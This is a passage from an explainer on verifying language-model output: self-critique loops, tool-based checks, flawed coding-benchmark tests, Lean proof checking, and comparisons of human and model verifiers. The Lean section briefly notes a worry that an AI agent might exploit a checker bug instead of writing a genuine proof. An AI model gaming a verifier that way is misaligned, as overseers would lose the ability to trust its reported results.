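The researchers also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so T was 4% and F was 7%, and its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. In Mystery Blocksworld it accepted only 3 of 103 correct plans. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones. GPT-4 was a much better verifier in ordinary Blocksworld, where T was 85% and F was 19%. This was the only task on which self-checking helped.

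In the last column of the table, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered the same prompt repeatedly until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this worked about as well as giving feedback. The researchers concluded that accurate verdicts and repeated attempts matter more than the content of the criticism. Blocksworld doesn't fit that conclusion well, because naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%.

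### A model that follows the program's steps

These results come from a 2023 model. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) repeated the planning comparison with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and a more detailed checking prompt. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held and write down the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does.

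The model solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks on its first attempt. It solved 89.3% when it checked its own plans by majority vote among five verdicts, and 91.5% when the validator checked them. On a set of package-delivery problems, self-checking without a vote raised the success rate from 60.7% to 93.2%, while the validator raised it to 95.0%.

Most of the gain came from the detailed instructions. The table shows the results of removing parts of the checking prompt, tested on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The model's first attempts solved about 56% of these problems.

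| Instructions for checking the plan | Solved after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The rules of the puzzle and three steps to carry out for each action | 79.5% |
| The three steps without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to reason through the plan | 57.5% |

However, the model has to be capable enough to follow the instructions. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld with this method.

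The validator still had an advantage on harder problems. On a test set with three to seven blocks, the model solved 79.5% with self-checking and 92.7% with the validator. On the harder of two sets of navigation puzzles, the figures were 43.5% and 52.3%. In the Blocksworld loop, the most common failure was accepting a wrong plan. Voting among five verdicts made this less common but raised the number of model calls per 1,000 problems from about 6,300 to 14,000, while VAL's verdicts need no model calls.

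If a designer can write the rules precisely enough for a model to apply them step by step, a program can often apply them with less computation and without mistakes. Bohnet and colleagues' approach is more useful when a program can't read the task, such as planning a holiday from requirements written in ordinary prose. Their experiments used a formal planning language, so they don't show how well the approach works on tasks like that.

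### Searching for evidence and running code

Settling whether the ship on the museum's bowl copies one on a Chinese dish requires a source, because no set of rules can do it. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a question, checks the answer with a tool, writes a critique and revises the answer. For factual questions, the tool is Google search. For maths problems, the model writes a short program as its answer, and a Python interpreter runs it and returns the result or an error message.

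The researchers also removed the tools to see how much they contributed. Without the search engine, the model had to generate the evidence itself. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Questions | Before checking | Revised with the tool | Revised without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
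| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 75.0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |

On the factual questions, accuracy rose by an average of 6.7 points with search and 1.5 points without it. Part of that difference may come from the search itself rather than the checking. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unfair to let only the correction step use a search engine, because the generator could have used it too.

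Gou and colleagues also applied their method to answers that the model had written using search. Checking raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. A check can help even when the generator has already searched. The TriviaQA gain is less impressive because the model had scored 72.9% without searching, only 2.6 points below the checked result.

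The interpreter contributed much less. Accuracy on the maths problems rose by an average of 7.0 points with it and 5.5 points without it. Running a program shows what it computed, but not whether that was the right thing to compute. If the model adds two prices when it should subtract one from the other, the program still runs without an error message.

A search also leaves much to the model's judgement. In *CRITIC*, the model wrote the query, and the search tool returned at most 400 characters from the top web page. The museum's model could search for the ship and find a page about a different bowl, or one that repeats a popular myth about Delft pottery. It could also misread a reliable source. The museum can reduce these risks by choosing which collections the tool searches and having the model quote the passage it relies on for a curator to read.

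Tools can also mislead the people who evaluate a pipeline. Gou and colleagues used a toxicity-scoring service to help models write less offensive text. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the service, and rose to 22.3% when the model had to score its own text. But the same service also measured the final result, so the experiment shows that the model could write text that the service scored as less toxic, not necessarily text that people find less offensive.

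Kamoi and colleagues' survey, which covers research up to May 2024, found that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available. It found no convincing success from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually easy to check. Bohnet and colleagues' later planning results fit that exception, because the model could check each plan one action at a time against explicit rules.

### Who writes the tests

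Unlike the interpreter alone, a test compares the code's result on a chosen input with the result the test's writer expected. Because a test covers only some inputs, a wrong program can pass. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, HumanEval's tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs.

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and its solution has to pass hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

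An audit found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks it covered. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other solutions that worked. One task was to make a program read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

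In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the bug they had read about and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. Some models could also pass flawed tests because the original solutions were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. The model had evidently learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

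The original fix passed the `get_annotation` test because the same change had introduced both the function and the test. Similarly, a model that writes its own tests can base both the code and the tests on the same assumption. Suppose the museum asks for a word-counting program, and the model assumes that "blue-and-white" is one word while the museum counts it as three. The test passes because the model wrote both the program and the test to count it as one.

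The audit can't show how often this happens, because it didn't examine tests that a model had written for its own code. The risk is probably greatest when the model has misunderstood the request, since it is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in both the code and the tests. Its tests should be better at catching slips in the code. If the model correctly expects 41 words but its program skips the last one and returns 40, running the test reveals the mistake even though the same model wrote both.

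A museum can get more independent tests without hiring a programmer. A curator could count the words in ten varied labels and supply the counts as expected results. If a model has to write the tests, it could be a different model from the one that wrote the program, and it could work from the museum's request without seeing the program. It then couldn't copy the program's assumptions, though it might make the same ones itself.

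### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests can rarely do. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People generally use a computer for this because there are so many steps. Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

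This is much stronger than a model's approval. The NVIDIA system's verifiers gave full marks 24 times out of 24 to a proof of a false result. A working proof checker would have rejected any attempted proof of an accurate formal version of that result.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Checking a proof of that size takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that one attempt to process the Fermat proof ran out of memory and another succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

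The checking of an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows what a thorough check involves. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which contained 17 million lines of Lean, on November 20, 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof.

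Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that researchers found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

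A proof might also assume what it is supposed to establish, because Lean lets an author add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

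All these checks establish that a formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena gives an apparent version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Natural numbers in Lean include zero, so the statement is false. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but a sound checker would reject any attempted proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the file covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a valid proof and a careless reader might think it established the whole theorem.

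The Riemann proof had an advantage here because a formal version of its statement already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this version for Mathlib more than a year earlier, and experts had examined it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the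 list would probably make the theorem false. But a successful proof would not reveal a mistake that left the theorem true.

A formal file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a narrower corollary. A pipeline that recorded only "Lean check passed" would miss this difference.

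The same problem arises when the museum compares dates. A model must translate the label's last sentence into a rule, such as "the repair year is later than the purchase year", and take both years from the entry. If it copies 1680 as the purchase year, the program will correctly find that 1911 is later and approve the incorrect label. A curator can catch this by reading the two years and the rule beside the original sentence, just as a mathematician can check a theorem's statement without reading the millions of lines that prove it.

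| Tool | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Other inputs may fail, or the expected results may be wrong | Working out good inputs and expected results |
| Calculator or constraint checker | The values obey the stated rules | A model may extract the wrong values, or the rules may leave something out | Writing the rules, after which each check costs very little |
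| Search | The retrieved source contains the passage | The source may be wrong or irrelevant, or the model may misread it | A search and at least one model call per claim, plus a person's time if the source needs checking |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its definitions and the axioms | The statement or its definitions may not express the intended claim | Writing the proof, running large checks and having an expert read the statement |

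## Human verifiers compared with model verifiers

The museum's curators could also check the labels. A curator knows things that no prompt mentions, but works more slowly than a model and costs more per label. Before giving the job to a model, the museum might have a curator and a model check the same labels and count how often they agree. But that count wouldn't show whether the model catches the errors that the curator catches.

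### What 85% agreement can hide

Suppose a curator reads 100 labels and rejects 15 for a serious error, such as a wrong date. The table compares three verifiers on those labels, treating the curator's verdicts as correct.

| Verifier | Bad labels rejected (of 15) | Good labels accepted (of 85) | Agreement with the curator | Kappa | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 3 | 82 | 85% | 0.22 | 87% |
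| Strict model | 14 | 71 | 85% | 0.57 | 99% |
| Approves every label unread | 0 | 85 | 85% | 0 | 85% |

All three agree with the curator on 85 labels, but the lenient model misses four in five of the serious errors. The strict model misses only one serious error but rejects 14 good labels. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as CAPA does for similarity between models. It reveals a verifier that approves everything, but it still combines missed errors and false alarms in one number, so the museum needs to measure T and F separately.

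Real verifiers can be just as uneven. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker. On claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. (The researchers had balanced the sample, so the rates for all claims may differ.)

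The curator can also be wrong. A model that rejects a label the curator accepted may have found an error the curator missed, or it may be applying a stricter rule. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, which the researchers attributed to the model's stricter view of what counts as overstatement. The two annotators agreed on only 88% of the claims they both labelled, and the models agreed less with the first annotator than with the second, so how accurate a model appears can depend on who checks it.

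### Comparisons against more reliable answers

Comparing the accuracy of people and models requires reference answers that are better than either. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a biomedical expert's labels as the reference. The task was to sort 3,177 pieces of text from 200 research abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. Earlier studies had often tested models on old public datasets or compared them with individual workers. This team used papers published after GPT-4's training data ended. It also screened its 415 Mechanical Turk workers, dropped poor performers after each batch, and collected 20 labels per piece through each of two interfaces.

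Most workers matched the expert on only 20% to 30% of the pieces. The group's accuracy depended heavily on how the team combined the labels. With the better interface, and after the team excluded the labels of workers it had dropped, a majority vote was right 49.0% of the time. An algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability reached 81.5% with the same labels. GPT-4 scored 83.6%, and a doctoral student in informatics who knew the categories well scored 85.9%.

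When the team added GPT-4's labels to the crowd's, treating it as one more worker, accuracy rose to 87.5%. With a plain majority vote, the same mixture scored 58.3%. The crowd was better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only 2 of the 16 combinations of interface and algorithm beat GPT-4 alone, and the team needed the expert's answers to identify them.

The crowd workers cost $4,508 and GPT-4 cost $122. These totals cover both interfaces and two GPT-4 settings, and the workers' total includes a qualification task. For one interface and one setting, labelling an abstract cost about $8.50 with workers and $0.30 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 work took two days to design and run, while the crowd work took weeks.

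Fact-checking is closer to the museum's task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and a model judged 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. Its majority verdict over 50 runs was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time.

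SAFE, a 2024 fact-checker, also relies on search and makes five queries per fact. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared it and another fact-checker, BAFE, against the majority verdict of three people with full internet access. BAFE agreed with the majority on 89.3% of facts, more than SAFE, although it made only one query per fact. This figure measures agreement with people, so it can't show whether BAFE or the majority was right when they disagreed.

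*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had separate reference answers for pairs of long factual responses. Models with checking tools matched the reference more often than human annotators did. But a model judge's setup mattered a great deal. Without tools, GPT-4o's score rose from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed only the prompt and how they extracted its answer.

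Two later studies covered a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public questions on specialist knowledge, long texts, facts and deception. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, with questions such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. The table gives the accuracy of group verdicts, not of individual people.

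| Study | People | Model | People and model combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 81.5% | 83.6% | 87.5% with the best of 16 methods |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | No gain on average |

The models beat the groups of people in all four studies, but the margins partly reflect who took part and which questions they answered. Xu and colleagues' raters were laypeople, and some questions were at graduate level. Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, which probably made the models' lead smaller than it would be on a random set of tasks.

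Jain and colleagues combined the two by having people decide only where the model's verdicts were inconsistent across runs. This applied to 280 sentences, on which no more than 62% of the runs agreed. The model judged 60.5% of these correctly and the human majority 71.3%, so using the human verdicts for them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

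Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than guessing.

### A test for replacing human annotators

Many tasks have no reference answers, because only people can decide whether a reply is comforting or a summary reads well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace a person as the judge on such tasks. The procedure needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 examples.

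Suppose three curators and a model judge the same 100 labels. The museum compares the model with one curator by counting, for each label, how many of the other two curators agree with the model and how many agree with that curator. Whichever has more agreement succeeds on that label, and a tie counts as a success for both.

Suppose that, out of 100 labels, the model does better than the curator on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The model then does at least as well as the curator on 88% of the labels, and the curator does at least as well as the model on 92%. Because the model is cheaper, it can pass the test while trailing the curator by less than a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

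A t-test then checks whether the data rule out a shortfall as large as ε. With 100 labels and this four-point shortfall, the model passes if ε is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1. The museum repeats the comparison for the other two curators and corrects for having run three tests. If the model passes against at least half of the curators, it may replace a curator.

Calderon and colleagues tested six 2024 models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied within specialist tasks. On images of skin lesions, every model passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as irregular borders. When the models rated the emotional support in replies to queer teenagers, all six failed on four of the ten aspects. The difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

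A model can pass the test without catching any errors. Suppose 10 of the 100 labels contain a serious error, and every curator rejects those 10 and accepts the other 90. A model that approves every label unread ties with each curator on 90 labels and loses on 10. It trails by 10 percentage points, which is close enough to pass against all three curators when ε is 0.2. Calderon and colleagues provide a version of the test for unbalanced data, which the museum would need if most of its labels were correct.

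A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws three people's verdicts on each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the chance-corrected agreement among the three before and after. By default, the model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of 10% or more. In the museum example, replacing one curator with the model that approves everything reduces agreement from a perfect 1 to about 0.47, so the model fails. The test also doesn't need the same people to judge every item.

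Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, or 47% with whichever prompt worked best. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness, so the museum can't rely on a pass from a different task. On an image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed.

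Neither test can find errors that the people and the model share. If three curators and the model all believe the same false story about Delft pottery, they will still agree perfectly after the model replaces a curator. The results also mean little when the people hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement among the people is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model answering at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

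### How independent people are

Shi and colleagues measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's, using φ, the error correlation that Kohli calculated for pairs of model judges. The correlation was 0.41 between the human majority and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. By Kohli's formula, the human majority and a model together count as about 1.42 independent votes, compared with 1.25 for the two models.

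People's errors still overlap with the model's more than chance would predict. Sonnet and the human majority were both wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Some items are hard for everyone. People also share gaps in knowledge with one another, like the Soylent workers who didn't know what a GUI was.

An assertive tone can distort how many factual errors human annotators perceive, according to research by Hosking and colleagues cited in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* This matters for checking language models because they can state a wrong date as fluently as a right one. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may explain why its human annotators did worse than the models, but it didn't test this.

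Human verdicts also vary between people and over time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the two annotators agreed on 78% to 84% of claims, depending on the set. Jain and colleagues' raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. A model doesn't tire during a batch, but it repeats its mistakes consistently, and a new prompt can change its verdicts as much as practice changes a person's.

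A paid worker may also pass the job to a model. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and recorded keystrokes to check the classifier's results. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

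This sample is small and old, and the task suits a chatbot. Workers have less reason to use one when they only have to click "accept" or "reject", and He and colleagues designed their interfaces so that copying text took longer than answering. But if a worker asks the model that wrote a label whether the label is right, the museum pays for a human check and gets the same model's check instead.

### Showing people the model's view first

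Independence matters less if help from a model makes people much better at finding errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in other models' answers. For most of the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the team knew what a good critique should mention.

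CriticGPT found many more of these seeded errors than contractors who reviewed code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The team thought they scored lower mainly because they made fewer comments and, to a lesser extent, because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

In another condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. On errors that ChatGPT made naturally, these reviews were more thorough than those by unaided contractors and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT mainly helped by finding errors, and the contractors mainly removed its false alarms.

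The team also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

Not all of this difference comes from better reviewing. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have accepted mistaken criticisms, and there were no correct answers to check the criticisms against.

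Jain and colleagues had reference answers, so they could measure separately how much a fact-checker's output helped human raters when its verdict was right and how much it hurt them when the verdict was wrong. They gave raters different parts of the output for sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence, without the verdict, worked best. When the verdict was right, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

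When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the verdict was right but fell significantly if it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than raters without help. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided the drop but also removed the gain.

The combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters had evidence to help them judge the uncertain sentences. Part of that gain may come from practice, since the assisted round came later and many raters could take part in both rounds. In a still later round, the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. These more practised raters were less accurate when they saw the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than when they had no help.

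The two 2026 studies also found that a model's help improves people's accuracy mainly when the model is right. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

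In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet had got wrong, the human majority's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. The majority would answer about 127 of those correctly without seeing Sonnet's answers, and about 71 after seeing them.

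The assisted raters did better on items that Sonnet had got right, but a verify step gains little from that because the pipeline already has the correct answer. Safety judgements also got worse, with the share of detailed unsafe plans that people correctly identified falling from 89.7% to 81.2%. The share fell less, to 84.9%, with a second method in which Gemini divided the task into smaller questions.

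These were not controlled experiments, and Shi and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the assistance alone. On two datasets, the suggestions came from models without search, while the models used for comparison had it, so some of the advice was probably worse than the comparison models' own answers. Even so, the results suggest that a museum should judge assistance by how often people still catch the model's mistakes, rather than by overall accuracy.

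### Dividing the work

For the museum, programs should check whatever they can compute, and a model should compare each remaining claim with the entry. This comparison is repetitive and requires no knowledge beyond the entry, and paying people to do it for every label would cost far more. In the direct comparisons, models were at least as accurate as groups of non-experts. None of those studies compared a model with a museum curator checking a subject they know well, so the results support replacing crowd workers more strongly than they support replacing curators.

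Curators should check the labels on which the model's verdicts vary between runs, once the museum has confirmed that the model is less accurate on them. They should also check labels where an error would be costly, however confident the model is, because it may make the same mistake every time. Curators should judge tone and emphasis too, since these depend on the museum's preferences. If a curator and the model are likely to share a belief, such as a popular story about Delft pottery, the museum needs to check the label against a source.

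The curator should receive the label and the entry without the model's verdict, reasoning or confidence, so that the two judgements stay separate. The museum's entries are short enough to show in full, but for a long source the model can supply quoted passages, as in Jain and colleagues' most successful condition. The model still has some influence by choosing which passages to quote, because a passage about the repair in 1911 won't help a curator notice that the potter made the bowl around 1680.

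The curator should record a verdict before seeing the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest this order to preserve human corrections, though they did not test it. The curator can then read the model's list of possible errors and add any that prove to be real, which should keep much of the benefit that McAleese and colleagues found. The museum should save both the original and revised verdicts to see whether the model's suggestions caused the curator to make an error or helped the curator avoid one.

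## What to do with the verdict

When the verifier rejects a label, the museum can discard it, have the generator write a new one from scratch, have the generator revise it using the verifier's feedback, or pass it to a curator. This choice can affect whether the verify step helps.

Suppose the generator writes 100 labels and 70 are correct. A mediocre verifier with T = 0.80 and F = 0.60 accepts 56 of the correct labels and 18 of the wrong ones. It rejects the other 26, of which 14 are correct and 12 are wrong.

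| What the museum does with the 26 rejected labels | Labels it can print | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Has each one written again once, from scratch | 100 | 70 to 74 | 70–74% |
| Has each one revised once | 100 | 67 | 67% |
| Passes them to a curator who gets them all right | 100 | 82 | 82% |

The result in the second row depends on why the labels were wrong. If each new label has the usual 70% chance of being correct, about 18 of the 26 will be right. If the generator misreads the same entries again, it gets the same 14 right and the museum gains nothing. The third row assumes that revision repairs 4 of the 12 wrong labels and spoils 7 of the 14 correct ones. In every row, the museum still prints the 18 wrong labels that the verifier accepted.

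### When revision lowers accuracy

Revision changes the number of correct answers by

net change = wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong

In the example, this is 4 − 7, or −3, even though the loop fixed some errors. The same verdicts raised accuracy when the museum used them as a filter. Filtering out a correct label only leaves a gap in the display case, but a generator told to fix a nonexistent fault may replace the correct label with a wrong one.

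If r is the share of rejected wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils, the loop pays only if

(1 − p)(1 − F)r > p(1 − T)d

Revision is riskier when the generator is more accurate, because more of its labels can be spoiled. If 95 of the 100 labels were correct, the same verifier would reject 19 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. Revision would then lower accuracy if it spoiled 3 of the 19, even if it fixed both wrong ones.

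### The dispute over self-correction

Early results made revision look better than this. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it up to four times, with the earlier drafts and criticisms in its prompt. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by an average of about 20 points. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. When ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 44 to 67.

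Maths was the exception, as no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT responded to 94% of the solutions with "everything looks good". The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, so the weak part of the loop was the model's verdict on its own answer.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that several published gains on reasoning tasks depended on outside help of this kind. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The researchers ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this help.

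| Model and questions | First answer | Loop stops when the answer is correct | Model decides whether to keep its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the loop uses the correct answer to decide whether to revise, no right answer can become wrong, so accuracy can't fall. It can rise even if the model has no skill at revising. The common-sense questions have five options, and a model told that its choice was wrong can guess at random among the other four, then among the remaining three. Two guesses would fix half of all errors on average, taking GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

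The last column shows what a real pipeline would get. GPT-4's small loss on common sense could be chance, because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions, but they measured GPT-3.5's large loss on more than 1,200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that a request to review the answer pushes the model to switch. The wording of that request matters, since GPT-4-Turbo ended only half a point lower on both sets when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain, rather than to look for problems.

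Huang and colleagues also objected that a loop uses several calls, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same number. On school maths, copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Their other objection was that the first prompt may be needlessly weak. On the required-words task, a clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without revision, and adding the *Self-Refine* loop lowered this to 75.1.

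Kamoi and colleagues used these objections to define a fair comparison, in which the first answer is the best the model can produce with the information available to the loop. *Self-Refine* did not meet this standard on some tasks because the examples in its first prompt had wrong labels, while its prompts for criticism and revision were sound. Their survey also found that training a model to give feedback can make self-correction work, though many of the successful projects used more than 100,000 training examples.

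A museum only needs to know whether the final labels are better than those it could get another way for the same money. The survey treats this as a separate research question from whether a model can improve on its own best work, and found that few papers had compared against strong enough alternatives.

### Finding an error and fixing it

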